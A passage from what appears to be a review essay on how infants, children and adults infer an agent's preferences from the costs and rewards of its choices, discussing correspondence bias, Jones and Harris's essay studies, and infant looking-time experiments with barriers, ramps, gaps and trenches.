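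Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, raises two problems for this account. First, it assumes that infants understand their own goals, although on this account they start with only sensations of light, sound and movement. Second, infants understand the goals of actions they have never performed, such as jumping over a barrier or climbing a hill. The second problem is serious for the narrow view but less so for the more modest idea that experience improves an understanding infants already have. Csibra and Gergely themselves expect infants to judge effort better as they learn what their own bodies can do.

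### Which findings the rules reproduce

An observer could also infer preferences from visible cues, without working out any rewards. The table shows how far four simple rules would go.

| Rule | Findings it reproduces | Findings it can't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach their goals efficiently | The barrier, hidden-obstacle and narrow-gap results | Any ranking of one goal above another |
| The thing approached more often is liked more | Woodward's result | The lack of an effect when there was only one object |
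| The thing approached for longer is liked more | Woodward's result, because the agent spends no time approaching the other toy | The lack of an effect when there was only one object |
| The thing approached over a higher obstacle is liked more | Preferences inferred from the height of a wall | Woodward's result, because there are no obstacles |

Counting an agent's past choices can explain some results that look like reasoning about an order of preference. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues (2024), in *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, describe a study by Mou, Province and Luo in which 16-month-olds saw an agent take A over B and B over C, and then expected it to take A over C. The agent had chosen A several times and C never, so an infant who only counted would expect the same thing. A harder test would use a chain of five objects and offer the second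 against the fourth, with the agent having chosen the two equally often, so that counting would not predict its choice.

A rule based on counting choices more clearly fails to explain older children's judgments, as in the experiments with Squirrel and with the puppet that chose one toy more consistently than another. Defenders of simple rules have to add to the rule to explain each result.

### Where the predictions differ

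Suppose an agent jumps a low wall to reach a square and a higher wall to reach a triangle, and the two actions happen equally often and take equally long. An observer who goes by frequency or duration has no reason to expect the agent to prefer either shape. Neither does one who uses the efficiency rule, because no jump was higher than it had to be. On the utility account, jumping the higher wall raises the lower bound on the triangle's reward, so the observer should expect the agent to choose the triangle when neither shape is behind a wall. An observer who uses the obstacle rule will expect the same, so this case can show that observers aren't only counting choices, but not that they weigh costs against rewards.

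The obstacle rule is harder to defend when the kind of cost varies. If the agent has to leap across a wide gap to reach the triangle and a narrow one to reach the square, neither obstacle is higher, but an observer who thinks in terms of effort will still expect the agent to prefer the triangle. For this reason, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) used walls, ramps and gaps in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*. However, a more general rule, that agents like whatever they work hardest for, could cover all three. This rule uses an abstract idea of effort but doesn't require subtracting costs from rewards, and it is probably the strongest alternative to the utility account.

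The simpler rules and the utility account differ most clearly when a preferred option becomes harder to reach. For example, an agent might always have taken a banana over a slice of watermelon when both were equally easy to reach, until a wall went up in front of the banana. An observer who has learned only that the banana is the agent's goal should expect the agent to take the most efficient route over the wall. An observer who counts past choices should also expect the agent to choose the banana. On the utility account, the choice depends on the cost of climbing the wall. If the banana's reward is 6, the watermelon's is 4, and the watermelon costs nothing, the agent should choose the banana when climbing costs 1, because 5 is more than 4. If climbing costs 3, the banana's utility falls to 3 and the agent should choose the watermelon. The earlier choices don't reveal how much more the agent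 likes the banana, so the observer can't predict exactly when it will switch, only that switching becomes more likely as the wall gets higher.

If the agent does switch to the watermelon and keeps taking it for long enough, an observer who counts choices will eventually decide that the agent prefers watermelon. An observer who judges by effort will decide the same, since the agent no longer makes any effort to get the banana. But an observer who subtracts costs from rewards can still think that the agent prefers the banana. A completely blocked goal is the extreme version of this test, and 11-month-olds gave no sign of taking the blockage into account in Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues' *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023).

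### One model or several rules

Utility theorists reply that their model covers all of these cases with one equation. Liu, Ullman and colleagues compared it with simpler models that used only costs, only rewards or particular visible cues. Only the full model could account for both their own results and earlier findings on efficiency and choice. The rules are simple individually but not as a set, because an infant who relied on them would need one about efficient routes, one about choices that checks for alternatives, one about effort that isn't tied to walls, and a way to decide between them when they conflict.

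This is a good reason for researchers to prefer the utility model as a summary of the evidence, but it is weaker evidence about what infants do, because infants could have separate abilities that develop at different times and together produce the same behaviour. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies left open whether infants represent cost and reward separately and only later combine them. The utility model is also less simple than its equation looks, because it needs assumptions about what agents usually want, how they plan and how often they make mistakes.

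Infants pass different tests at different ages, which gives some support to the idea that the abilities are separate. Nine-month-olds expect an agent to take the straight path once a barrier is removed, but they don't infer a hidden obstacle when they see an agent jump. A utility theorist can reasonably answer that imagining an unseen object is harder than looking at an empty path. But if task demands can explain every failure, then failures can't count as evidence against the model.

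Schlingloff and colleagues found no sign that ten-month-olds expect an agent to choose whichever of two identical goals takes less effort to reach, and they suggest a more specific limit. An infant can see which of two routes to one goal is shorter, but comparing two goals requires estimating how much each is worth to the agent and how much effort it takes to reach, while keeping in mind an option that the agent may never take. Infants might therefore be able to compare routes well before they can compare goals.

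## The view that observers mistake constrained behaviour for preference

Adults know far more than infants about effort and obstacles, but many social psychologists think adults use this knowledge too little when they explain what other people do. On this view, someone who sees Ann take the apple tends to conclude that she likes apples, even when the barrier in front of the banana is plainly visible.

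### Heider and Kelley

This tradition goes back to the Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider, whose 1958 book described how people explain behaviour in everyday life. He distinguished causes in the person, such as lasting traits, from causes in the situation. As *Correspondence Bias: Measurement, Consequences, and Correction* explains, Heider expected observers to favour causes in the person.

Harold Kelley later proposed two principles for weighing these causes. His *discounting principle* is that a cause counts for less when another plausible cause is present. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, compare this to watching a balloon rise on a windy day. The balloon may contain helium, but the wind alone could have lifted it. Kelley's *augmenting principle* covers causes that work against an action, which Rosenfield and Stephan call inhibitory causes. They explain that the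 stronger these are, the more weight an observer should give to whatever caused the action.

Both principles follow from the assumption that agents maximise reward minus cost. If the skipped option has a higher cost, the agent may have taken the other one only to avoid that cost, so the choice is weaker evidence of a preference. This is the discounting principle. If the option taken has a higher cost, the agent must prefer it by more than the difference in cost, which is the augmentation principle. Kelley's principles give the direction of each adjustment but not its size.

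### The essay experiments

*The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) provides the best-known evidence that people make too little allowance for constraints on behaviour. Jones and Harris gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a politics exam. Some heard that the exam question had assigned the writer a side, and others that the writer had been free to choose. The students then predicted how the writer would respond to ten statements about Cuba, giving a score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). The students' own average was 32.

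When the writers had chosen their side, readers gave the writer of the pro-Castro essay an average of 59.6 and the writer of the anti-Castro essay 17.4. When the exam question had assigned the side, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9. Readers took the assignment into account, but they still thought the two writers held quite different views.

Jones and Harris wondered whether some readers had missed the instruction or doubted that an examiner would give it. They repeated the study with a speech for a college debate, where people often argue for things they don't believe. Readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech rated the writer's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, so they had understood the constraint. Some readers first wrote a speech for an assigned side themselves, but this didn't consistently change their judgements.

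A third experiment used tape-recorded speeches by a northern or southern student about racial segregation. The speaker had a list of ready-made arguments, so a fluent speech was weaker evidence that he had thought of the arguments himself. The table shows the gap between the average scores participants gave to people arguing for each side. The segregation scale was longer, so the last column gives the best comparison.

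| Experiment | Gap when the writer chose the side | Gap when someone else chose it | Share of the gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam answer | 42.2 | 21.2 | 50% |
| Castro, debate speech | 34.8 | 17.6 | 51% |
| Segregation, northern speaker | 52.4 | 29.8 | 57% |
| Segregation, southern speaker | 51.9 | 25.3 | 49% |

On average, an assigned position influenced readers about half as much as a chosen one, but readers disagreed a lot. In the first experiment, scores for the assigned pro-Castro essay had a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 3 or 4 in the other conditions. Jones and Harris suggest that some readers relied mostly on the essay while others almost ignored it.

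They also point out that the writers still had some freedom. A writer could have refused the assignment, and one who accepted could choose and organise the arguments. The researchers would have expected the gap to disappear if the writers had read out someone else's speech under strong pressure.

Later studies found the same pattern with other topics and situations. *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022) cites 13 of them and reports that Jones considered the effect a candidate for the most repeatable finding in social psychology. This is good evidence that the effect is real, but not that people often make such inferences in everyday life. Gilbert and Malone observe that experimenters deliberately choose situations whose power people will underestimate, because those are the interesting ones.

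### How the mistake might happen

Gilbert and Malone argue that correspondence bias is several different errors with the same result. To allow for a constraint, an observer has to notice it, know how people usually behave under it, and compare this with what the person did, and can go wrong at any of these steps.

An observer may not notice the constraint. Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz randomly assigned students to be questioners or contestants in a quiz game. The questioners wrote their own questions and could draw on any obscure facts they knew. The contestants did badly, as anyone would have, but observers still thought the questioners were more intelligent. Many constraints are hard to see because, like a parent's threat, they exist mainly in the mind of the person they affect.

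An observer who notices a constraint may still misjudge how strong it is. Gilbert and Malone describe a 1980 study by Sherman in which nearly three-quarters of students predicted that they would refuse if an experimenter asked them to write an essay against their own views. When students were actually asked, about two-thirds wrote it. Someone who expects most people to refuse will treat such an essay as stronger evidence of the writer's views than it is. Lee Ross made this kind of misjudgement central to what he called the *fundamental attribution error*, people's tendency to underestimate the power of situations. People can also overestimate that power. In another study, supervisors who had watched a worker closely overestimated how much their watching had kept the worker honest.

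Finally, observers may know about a constraint but correct for it too little. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull showed people a silent video of a woman who looked nervous, with subtitles giving the topics she was discussing. Viewers with no other task thought she was a less anxious person if the topics were her sexual fantasies than if they were her hobbies, because the fantasies could explain her nerves. Viewers who had to memorise the topics did not make this correction, even though they had the topics in mind. Gilbert and Malone conclude that people first infer a trait with little effort, then need attention to correct the inference. In line with this, *Correspondence Bias: Measurement, Consequences, and Correction* reports that making information about the situation easier to process helped the people most prone to the bias.

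Observers can also work in the reverse order. Krull found that when people wanted to learn about the situation, they first inferred what it was like, then corrected for the person. When they were busy, they gave the situation too much weight. So the bias may depend partly on the question the observer wants to answer, and a researcher who asks which toy an agent likes has already directed the observer's attention to the agent.

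Gilbert and Malone describe a fourth error, in which knowing about a situation changes how an observer sees the behaviour. Someone who expects an interview about sex to be stressful may see more anxiety in an ambiguous fidget. This error matters less for choices between objects, because taking an apple looks much the same whatever the observer expects.

### The inherence heuristic

In 2014, Andrei Cimpian and Erika Salomon proposed a broader account, in which people explain things using whatever information comes to mind most easily, usually information about the thing itself. They call this shortcut the *inherence heuristic*. If an observer wonders why Ann eats apples, facts about Ann and apples will come to mind before facts about what the shop had in stock. The observer may decide that she likes apples without ever recalling what the shop had.

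This differs from correcting too little, because the observer has nothing to correct for. It also suggests a simple remedy, which is to tell observers about the constraint. Amemiya and colleagues report that the bias towards such explanations appears when nobody has reminded or told people about causes in the environment. They add that constraints that don't change over time may be especially easy to overlook. The heuristic therefore plausibly explains what happens when observers would have to think of the constraint unprompted. It explains the essay experiments less well, because the researchers told readers about the instruction and the readers remembered it.

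### Why the inference may be reasonable

Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The “Fundamental Attribution Error” is rational in an uncertain world*, reject the assumption behind the usual criticism of the readers, which is that the instruction fully explained the essay. If a few of Castro's fiercest opponents would refuse to write in his favour, a completed pro-Castro essay is at least weak evidence that the writer isn't one of them.

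Suppose that 30% of students support Castro and always write a pro-Castro essay when told to, while the other 70% refuse with probability r. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who wrote the essay supports Castro is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − r))

| Chance that an opponent refuses (r) | Chance that the writer supports Castro |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 2% | 30% |
| 15% | 34% |
| 33% | 39% |
| 75% | 63% |
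| 100% | 100% |

If nobody ever refuses, the essay is no evidence of the writer's view, and the probability that the writer supports Castro stays at 30%. Even a small chance of refusal justifies some inference, but only a small one. Someone who expected about 75% to refuse, as Sherman's students did, could reasonably conclude that the writer probably supports Castro. At the refusal rate Sherman observed, about 33%, the writer would still more likely be an opponent.

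Walker and colleagues use a more detailed model, in which attitudes and pressures vary in strength:

P(action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + d)))

Here d is how strongly the person is inclined towards the action, and s is how strongly the situation encourages it. With two options, this is the same as the noisy choice rule in the naive utility calculus when κ is 1, where d corresponds to the difference in reward and s to the difference in cost. So under this model, the essay readers are doing inverse planning, with the instructor's displeasure as the cost of refusing.

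They illustrate the model with visitors to a museum that asks for donations. If the average visitor has an inclination of 0, an observer who sees someone donate freely should estimate that person's inclination at 0.39. If the situation discourages donating (s = −3), the estimate rises to 0.75, which is Kelley's augmentation. If a staff member is pleading for money (s = 3), it falls to 0.08, which is discounting. The estimate stays above zero because a few people would walk past even then.

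The model reproduces the pattern that Jones and Harris found with the Castro essays. In the 2022 version, Walker and colleagues assume that a student with neutral views would write the assigned essay 88% of the time. They calculate that the bias would almost disappear only if compliance were above about 98%. But the instruction is less binding in the model than 88% suggests. Walker and colleagues also assume that many students have strong views, so only about half of Castro's opponents in the model would write in his favour. A reader would be justified in drawing such a strong inference from an essay only if they expected many students to refuse.

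Walker and colleagues say they aimed to match the general pattern of the results, not their exact size. Their argument shows that it isn't a mistake to infer something from an assigned essay, but it doesn't show that readers inferred the right amount. To judge that, researchers need to know how many refusals readers expected. Morris and Larrick asked participants this when they repeated the Castro study in 1995. Participants expected about 85% of people to comply, and their conclusions about the writer were consistent with their own estimates. This is good evidence that they reasoned sensibly from their beliefs, though those beliefs could still have been wrong. If anything, 85% is higher than the compliance rate Sherman observed, whereas Ross would predict a lower estimate. But Sherman's students underestimated their own compliance, so people's estimates may depend heavily on how researchers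 ask for them.

Another result is harder to explain as a general neglect of situations. Quattrone told readers that the writer of an essay about legalising marijuana already held the view expressed in it, then asked whether the experimenters had pressured the writer. Readers inferred some pressure to take the essay's position, even though the writer's own opinion could explain the essay. Walker and colleagues point out that their model predicts this too, because neither an opinion nor an instruction guarantees that someone will write such an essay, so the essay is evidence of both.

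They deliberately leave studies of distracted observers out of their model. A viewer who is memorising the topics of an interview has as much reason as any other viewer to think that sexual fantasies are embarrassing to discuss. If that viewer makes less allowance for the topic than someone who isn't busy, uncertainty about the constraint can't be the reason. Both accounts can be right, because people might make reasonable allowances only when they have time to think.

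### What this predicts for a skipped option

Taking an object usually reveals less about a person than writing an essay does. An essay's arguments and wording can make it seem sincere, and picking up the only toy within reach involves neither. If those details partly explain why observers mistake constrained behaviour for preference, the effect should be smaller for toys than for essays, but still present. Observers should say that the agent prefers what it took more often than is justified given the constraint, but less often than if both options had been easy to get.

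The likely remedy depends on the cause. If observers overlook the barrier, pointing it out should be enough. If they underestimate how hard it is to get past, they need better information about the agent's abilities. If they correct too little for it, they should make the mistake even when they can describe the barrier accurately, and more often when they are busy.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how binding the constraint was. When a toy is on a high shelf, a child who badly wanted it might have fetched a chair, just as a committed opponent of Castro might have refused to write a pro-Castro essay. Taking the toy on the low shelf is therefore weak evidence of a preference. Amemiya and colleagues suggest that stories about people overcoming obstacles could encourage observers to infer preferences in this way. If the other toy is impossible to get and the child has to take something,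 the choice is no evidence of a preference. Observers who still infer one are making an error even by the standards of Walker and colleagues, so this case is the fairest test of the pessimistic view.

None of these accounts predicts that observers will think the agent prefers the option it skipped. At most, an observer who discounts the choice completely will keep their earlier beliefs about the agent's tastes.

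## Do infants combine cost and reward in one inference?

The best evidence that people can weigh costs against rewards from infancy comes from 2017 experiments in which Liu and colleagues tested 80 ten-month-olds using walls, ramps and gaps.

### Ranking two goals by what an agent will do to reach them

In the first experiment, infants watched an animated circle, square and triangle. In each scene, the square or the triangle jumped and made a noise, and the circle turned and set off towards it. A barrier then dropped into the circle's path. The circle looked up at the top of the barrier, then either made a positive "Mmmm!" sound and jumped over, or made a neutral "Hmmm…" sound and returned to its starting point.

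The circle jumped a low barrier to reach the square but refused a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach the triangle but refused a high one. If the barriers cost 2, 4 and 6, these choices put bounds on both rewards:

| Barrier | Cost | To reach the square | To reach the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | Jumps | Not shown |
| Medium | 4 | Refuses | Jumps |
| High | 6 | Not shown | Refuses |
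| Reward | | Between 2 and 4 | Between 4 and 6 |

An observer couldn't tell from the jumps alone which character the circle prefers. The jumps show that the square is worth more than 2 to the circle and the triangle more than 4, so the square could still be worth 9. The refusals alone show that the square is worth less than 4 and the triangle less than 6, so the triangle could be worth only 1. An observer who uses both the jumps and the refusals can tell that the circle prefers the triangle.

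In the test, the circle stood on level ground, equally far from both characters, and repeatedly went to one of them. Infants who had worked out the ranking should have expected it to choose the triangle, and looked longer when it chose the square.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness for a second group of infants, and with gaps of different widths for a third. In the table, the "less valued" character is the one for which the agent had accepted only the lowest cost. Effect sizes are in standard deviations.

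| What varied | Infants | Looking time when the agent chose the less valued character | Looking time when it chose the more valued one | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier height | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s | 0.50 |
| Ramp steepness | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s | 0.41 |
| Gap width | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s | 0.40 |
| All three | 80 | 27.0 s | 21.6 s | 0.42 |

Before the first experiment, the researchers weren't sure whether infants would look longer at an expected choice or an unexpected one. They predicted the direction for the next two experiments and preregistered the third. Each result is only moderately strong on its own (two-tailed p-values of 0.019, 0.031 and 0.036), but together they are much more convincing (p < 0.001).

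### What the infants might have noticed

In all three experiments, the agent approached and refused each character equally often, and the harder jumps took no longer than the easier ones, so infants couldn't have relied on frequency or duration.

Other visible differences could explain the results of individual experiments. A jump over a higher barrier is also longer and faster. On the ramps, the agent always travelled equally far and fast, but it ended up higher on steeper ones. The gaps removed the difference in height, but wider gaps again needed longer and faster jumps. None of these features alone explains all three results, which is why Liu and colleagues think that infants used a more abstract idea of effort.

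Liu describes three of the simpler models that couldn't explain all the findings. One measured cost by path length, one measured reward by how often the agent chose a goal, and one kept cost and reward separate. The path-length model, for example, doesn't predict a preference for either character in the ramp experiment, because the paths were equally long.

However, two simpler explanations remain. Infants may have used the rule that agents like whatever they work hardest for. Or they may have paid attention only to the medium barrier, which the circle jumped for the triangle and refused for the square. The cost was the same in both cases, so this is an ordinary sign of preference that infants could have noticed without comparing the three barriers. In a later study with the same design, Liu and colleagues reported evidence against this second explanation.

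Infants seem to treat cost as a matter of degree well before ten months. In an experiment that Liu describes, six-month-olds first watched an agent leap over a tall barrier, then saw it face a low one. They looked longer when it jumped much higher than necessary than when it barely cleared the barrier. An infant who knew only that agents go around or over obstacles would have no reason to expect the lower jump. The experiment shows that infants compare costs, but because the agent had only one goal, it doesn't show that they use those costs to judge rewards.

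### Danger as a cost

Jumping a deep trench takes no more effort than jumping a shallow one, but a fall would do more harm. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) used this difference to test whether infants treat danger as a cost. They repeated the 2017 design with 32 infants aged 13 months, changing only the depth of the trenches. The agent's jumps were identical, and it never fell. Infants still looked longer when the agent later chose the character for which it had taken the smaller risk.

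In a second task, the agent had to jump either a shallow trench or a deep one to reach one of two identical characters. Thirteen-month-old infants looked longer when the agent jumped the deep trench. When a star hovered over each trench instead, they looked longer at the shallow one, so a general preference for looking at deep trenches doesn't explain the result.

Before these tests, infants had seen a ball shatter at the bottom of the deeper trenches, so they might have learned to associate depth with breakage. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the second task over Zoom with 42 infants aged 12 to 15 months, using a soft ball that sprang back into shape, and got the same result.

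They also ran all three versions with ten-month-olds, 102 in total. Each cell lists the looking time for the choice infants should find unexpected, then the time for the expected choice.

| Task | 12 to 15 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a preference from danger | 24.6 s, 21.5 s | 19.5 s, 19.2 s |
| Expecting the safer choice, in the laboratory | 26.5 s, 21.6 s | 25.0 s, 20.3 s |
| Expecting the safer choice, online | 22.4 s, 17.6 s | 16.0 s, 18.2 s |

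The older infants passed every version, while the ten-month-olds passed only the laboratory version of the second task. This is only weak evidence that infants start to infer preferences from danger at around their first birthday, because the two age groups didn't differ significantly on the task that tested this (p = 0.42). They did differ in whether they expected the safer choice, once the researchers had combined the laboratory and online results (p = 0.015). The evidence for improvement with age is therefore stronger for recognising danger than for inferring preferences from it. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to stand and walk may help, since most ten-month-olds can't yet do either unaided.

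Utility theorists can easily explain this pattern, because infants would have to recognise danger as a cost before they could weigh it against a reward. But infants who used separate rules for effort and danger could show the same pattern if they learned the danger rule later.

Liu and colleagues propose two ways of adding danger to the utility equation. The simpler one subtracts it as a further cost, D:

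U(a, s) = R(s) − C(a) − D(a)

The other considers everything that might happen, and weights the reward of each outcome by its probability:

U(a) = Σ P(sᵢ | a) R(sᵢ) − C(a)

Suppose reaching the other side is worth 10, the jump costs 1 and the agent has a 10% chance of falling. If a fall is worth −5 in the shallow trench and −50 in the deep one, the shallow jump has a utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 − 1 = 7.5, and the deep one has 3. Both equations can explain the results, but the second requires much more of infants because they would have to imagine a fall that never happens.

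Danger may also have played a part in the 2017 experiments. Nineteen adults who were asked about the trenches thought that jumps over wider ones took more effort and were more likely to fail. Infants who watched the gap experiment could have been responding to either cost.

### Predicting a choice from its costs

Schlingloff and colleagues found no sign that ten-month-olds expect an agent to choose the easier of two identical goals, which an observer with a full utility calculus should also expect. The infants watched an agent jump a high wall to get one banana and a low wall to get another, and then saw it choose between the two. Their looking times did not differ significantly between the two choices in either version of the experiment. In the first, 24 infants looked slightly longer when the agent jumped the high wall (29.9 seconds, against 27.1). In the second, which had no sound effects,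 another 24 looked slightly longer when it jumped the low wall (25.5 seconds, against 21.0).

Schlingloff and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile this with the 2017 results. The infants may have thought that the banana behind the high wall was better, since the agent had made more effort to get it. This would weaken the prediction. Suppose the walls cost 2 and 5, and each banana's reward could be anything from 0 to 10. If the bananas are equally good, the agent should always choose the low wall. If their rewards can differ, the earlier jumps show that one is worth more than 2 and the other more than 5, and the low wall is the better choice only 69% of the time. An experiment with 24 infants could easily miss such a weak expectation.

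The researchers also tested whether infants expect an agent to want more of what it likes. An agent that had always chosen a banana over a strawberry, or the reverse, could now go to one piece of its usual fruit or to three. Infants tended to look longer when it went to three, although a utility maximiser who likes bananas should usually want more of them. But the infants had never seen three pieces together, so they may have looked longer because the group was new.

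Older infants do somewhat better. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues showed 48 infants of 14 to 16 months an agent about to set off towards one of two identical balls, then froze the film. When the infants looked at the balls, they spent 61% of that time on the nearer one, which was more than chance. With the balls removed and only two doorways left, they spent 54% on the nearer doorway, which was not clearly above chance. But a direct comparison of the two conditions gave no evidence of a difference. The infants may also have looked for a ball near the agent and stopped at the first one they found. The researchers suggest a follow-up in which the nearest ball isn't the easiest to reach.

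### When the usual goal is blocked

Stojnić and colleagues tested 11-month-olds on six related tasks, with 47 to 49 infants in each. Infants looked longer when an agent that had taken efficient routes around obstacles later took a needless detour (p = 0.008). They also looked longer when an agent abandoned its usual object for a new one in an unchanged layout, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.049).

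In the blocked-goal task, infants saw an agent repeatedly go to the same one of two objects. The agent then switched to the other object, either while its usual goal was still within reach or while obstacles blocked the way to it. If blocking a goal makes its cost unlimited, the switch makes sense only when the usual goal is blocked, so infants should look longer when that goal is still within reach. They looked almost equally long at both events (F = 0.02, p = 0.891).

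We can compare this null result with the three 2017 experiments by dividing the average difference in looking time by how much that difference varied between infants. On this scale, the effect in the 2017 experiments was about 0.44. In the blocked-goal task it was about 0.02, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.29. The task therefore probably didn't produce an effect as large as the one in 2017, but it could have produced a smaller one that the researchers missed.

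Even a true difference of zero wouldn't show that infants can't weigh costs against rewards. The task also required them to expect the agent to keep the same goal when the layout changed, and they may not have. In another of the tasks, they looked no longer when a familiar agent switched objects in a new layout than when a new agent chose the same object. The new agent may have attracted attention simply because it was new, but infants may also have treated the changed layout as a new place and dropped their expectations about the familiar agent's goal. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that treating the layout as a new place could also explain the blocked-goal result. They also suggest that the blockage itself may have been surprising. If so, infants would have looked longer at the event they should have found easier to understand, which could have cancelled out the expected difference.

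The displays also had fewer cues than those in the 2017 experiments. Liu and colleagues' agent turned towards its goal, looked at the barrier and made a sound before it jumped or turned back. Stojnić and colleagues showed silent shapes without eyes, moving around a grid seen from above, and tested infants at home over Zoom. These conditions can't explain every failure, because the same infants passed the efficiency task. But while infants were getting to know the agent, the layout kept changing in the blocked-goal task and stayed the same in both tasks that they passed.

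Researchers disagree about how much weight to give results from such simple displays. *Simplicity and validity in infant research* (2022) accepts good reasons for concern but argues against dismissing results merely because the displays are unlike everyday life. The same argument applies whether infants fail or succeed at a task. The blocked-goal result is a reason to doubt that 11-month-olds readily apply a utility calculus to unfamiliar scenes, but it is weak evidence that they lack one.

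### How reliable the evidence is

The 2017 and danger experiments share several authors, including Liu and Spelke, so a replication by an independent group would add more than another study from the same group. It would need about 120 infants, more than most laboratories test in a single experiment, to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 on the scale above.

A replication by several laboratories has raised doubts about a related finding, Cannon and Woodward's report that 11-month-olds look ahead to the object a hand usually grasps, even after that object has swapped places with another. In *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019), infants anticipated the hand's old path instead. This study measured where infants looked before the action was complete, whereas the 2017 experiments measured how long they looked afterwards, so it doesn't directly contradict them. But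 it suggests that infants' expectations about goals depend on how researchers measure them.

Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend looking-time studies as valid and reliable, arguing that infants' reactions to unexpected events agree across measures. However, Kile, Verner and colleagues (2024), in *Where's the Magic?*, report that infants no longer distinguished unexpected events from control events when a person presented the events at home or repeated them. This is a short conference abstract, so it deserves less weight than the full studies. Infants in the online danger experiment were also at home, and those over a year old did distinguish the events, although they watched animations.

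The critique in *How we know what babies know* is more relevant to danger. It points out that infants who have just started walking will explore the edge of a drop and then walk over it anyway, so infants can pay attention to a drop without understanding what it could do to someone. This doesn't explain why infants expected the agent to choose the character for which it had risked more, since that test had no trenches. But it is a reason to be cautious about how much 13-month-olds understand about falling.

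Studies of what infants choose avoid some of these problems. In *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (Woo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 16-month-olds watched two characters try to push boulders uphill. One helper aided the character on the steep hill, and another aided the character on the gentle hill. When the researchers held up paper versions of the helpers, 15 of 20 toddlers reached for the one who had helped on the steep hill. In a later experiment, toddlers looked more at a helper who had aided a weak character than at one who had aided a strong character with the same task. This suggests that toddlers understand that the same action can have different costs for different agents, but it doesn't show that they use those costs to work out what an agent wants.

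### An experiment that could decide between the accounts

Researchers could distinguish a joint inference from simpler rules by adding a test to the 2017 design. Infants would first learn, as before, that the circle jumps the medium barrier for the triangle but not for the square. They would then see the square on open ground and the triangle behind the medium barrier.

With the costs in the first table, the triangle is worth between 4 and 6 and costs 4, so its utility is between 0 and 2. The square is worth between 2 and 4 and costs nothing extra, so its utility is between 2 and 4. An infant who subtracts costs from rewards should expect the circle to choose the square, even though the circle prefers the triangle and has always jumped the medium barrier to reach it. An infant who thinks that agents go for whatever they work hardest for, or who remembers only what the circle did at that barrier,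 should expect it to choose the triangle.

Infants might also expect the square because they think agents avoid barriers. To test this, researchers could put a very low barrier, with a cost of 1, in front of the triangle. The triangle's utility would then be between 3 and 5. If all rewards within the bounds are equally likely, the triangle would be the better choice about 88% of the time. Infants who only expect agents to avoid barriers would still expect the square, while infants who weigh costs against rewards would usually expect the triangle.

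The predictions depend on how much effort infants think each barrier takes, so researchers would need to test several heights. If infants switched from expecting the triangle to expecting the square as the barrier got higher, this would be strong evidence for a single inference. If ten-month-olds always expected the triangle but older infants switched, that would suggest infants first learn to judge value from effort and only later learn to subtract effort from value.

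## Do children see that a skipped option may be the preferred one?

By the age of five, children can follow a story about who finds what difficult, so researchers can tell them how difficult an action is for an agent and ask what the agent likes. *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments that did this with 96 children aged five and six, including the experiment with Ernie and the two boxes. The 2014 conference paper on the same experiments, whose samples also add up to 96, gives the number of children who answered correctly in each.

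### Naming the treat on the tall box

Before Ernie chose anything, the experimenter asked each child which box would be harder for him to climb. Five of the 16 children picked the short box, and the experimenter corrected them. Ernie then climbed the short box quickly. He climbed the tall box, which was about twice as high, slowly and out of breath. After seeing both of his choices, 12 of the 16 children said he most liked the treat he had left on the tall box.

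Ernie took each treat once, so children who ignored the climb could not tell which one he preferred by counting his choices. They could still have answered correctly by picking the treat that moved between the two trials. To rule this out, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed the control group the same choices with the treats on the table beside the boxes. One treat still moved, but neither was harder to get, and the children's answers were close to chance.

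The result is in the right direction but not very strong. If all 16 children had been guessing, at least 12 would have named the right treat about 4% of the time. If the climb made no difference, a gap between the two groups at least as large as 12 against 7, in either direction, would come up about 15% of the time.

The control also does not rule out a simpler explanation. Discussing a later experiment, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that children may think desirable things belong in high places, because parents often put treats out of reach. Ernie's favourite was always the treat that ended up on the tall box, and in the control group nothing was on a box. A child who thought the best treats are kept high up would therefore have passed the test and guessed in the control.

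### Working out who can't climb

In the second experiment, the children knew what the puppets liked and had to work out which one could climb the tall box. The experimenter said that Cookie Monster liked cookies better than crackers, that Grover liked both equally, and that only one of them could climb it. When both treats were on the short box, each puppet took the cookie. When the cookie was on the tall box, each took the cracker.

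The puppets behaved identically, and neither tried to climb the tall box. Even so, 12 of 16 children said Cookie Monster was the one who couldn't climb. Another 16 children saw a version in which Grover preferred clovers to daisies and Cookie Monster liked both, and 13 of them said Grover was the one who couldn't climb.

The noisy choice rule shows why this is the right answer. Suppose a cookie is worth 6 to Cookie Monster and a cracker is worth 2, and climbing the tall box costs an extra 1 for a puppet who can climb. If Cookie Monster could climb, the cookie would have a utility of 5 and he would choose the cracker only about 5% of the time. If he couldn't, he would always choose the cracker. Grover's choice is much less informative because he likes both treats equally. Even if he could climb, he would choose the cracker 73% of the time to save effort. An observer who began with no idea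 which puppet could climb should now be 94% sure that Cookie Monster can't.

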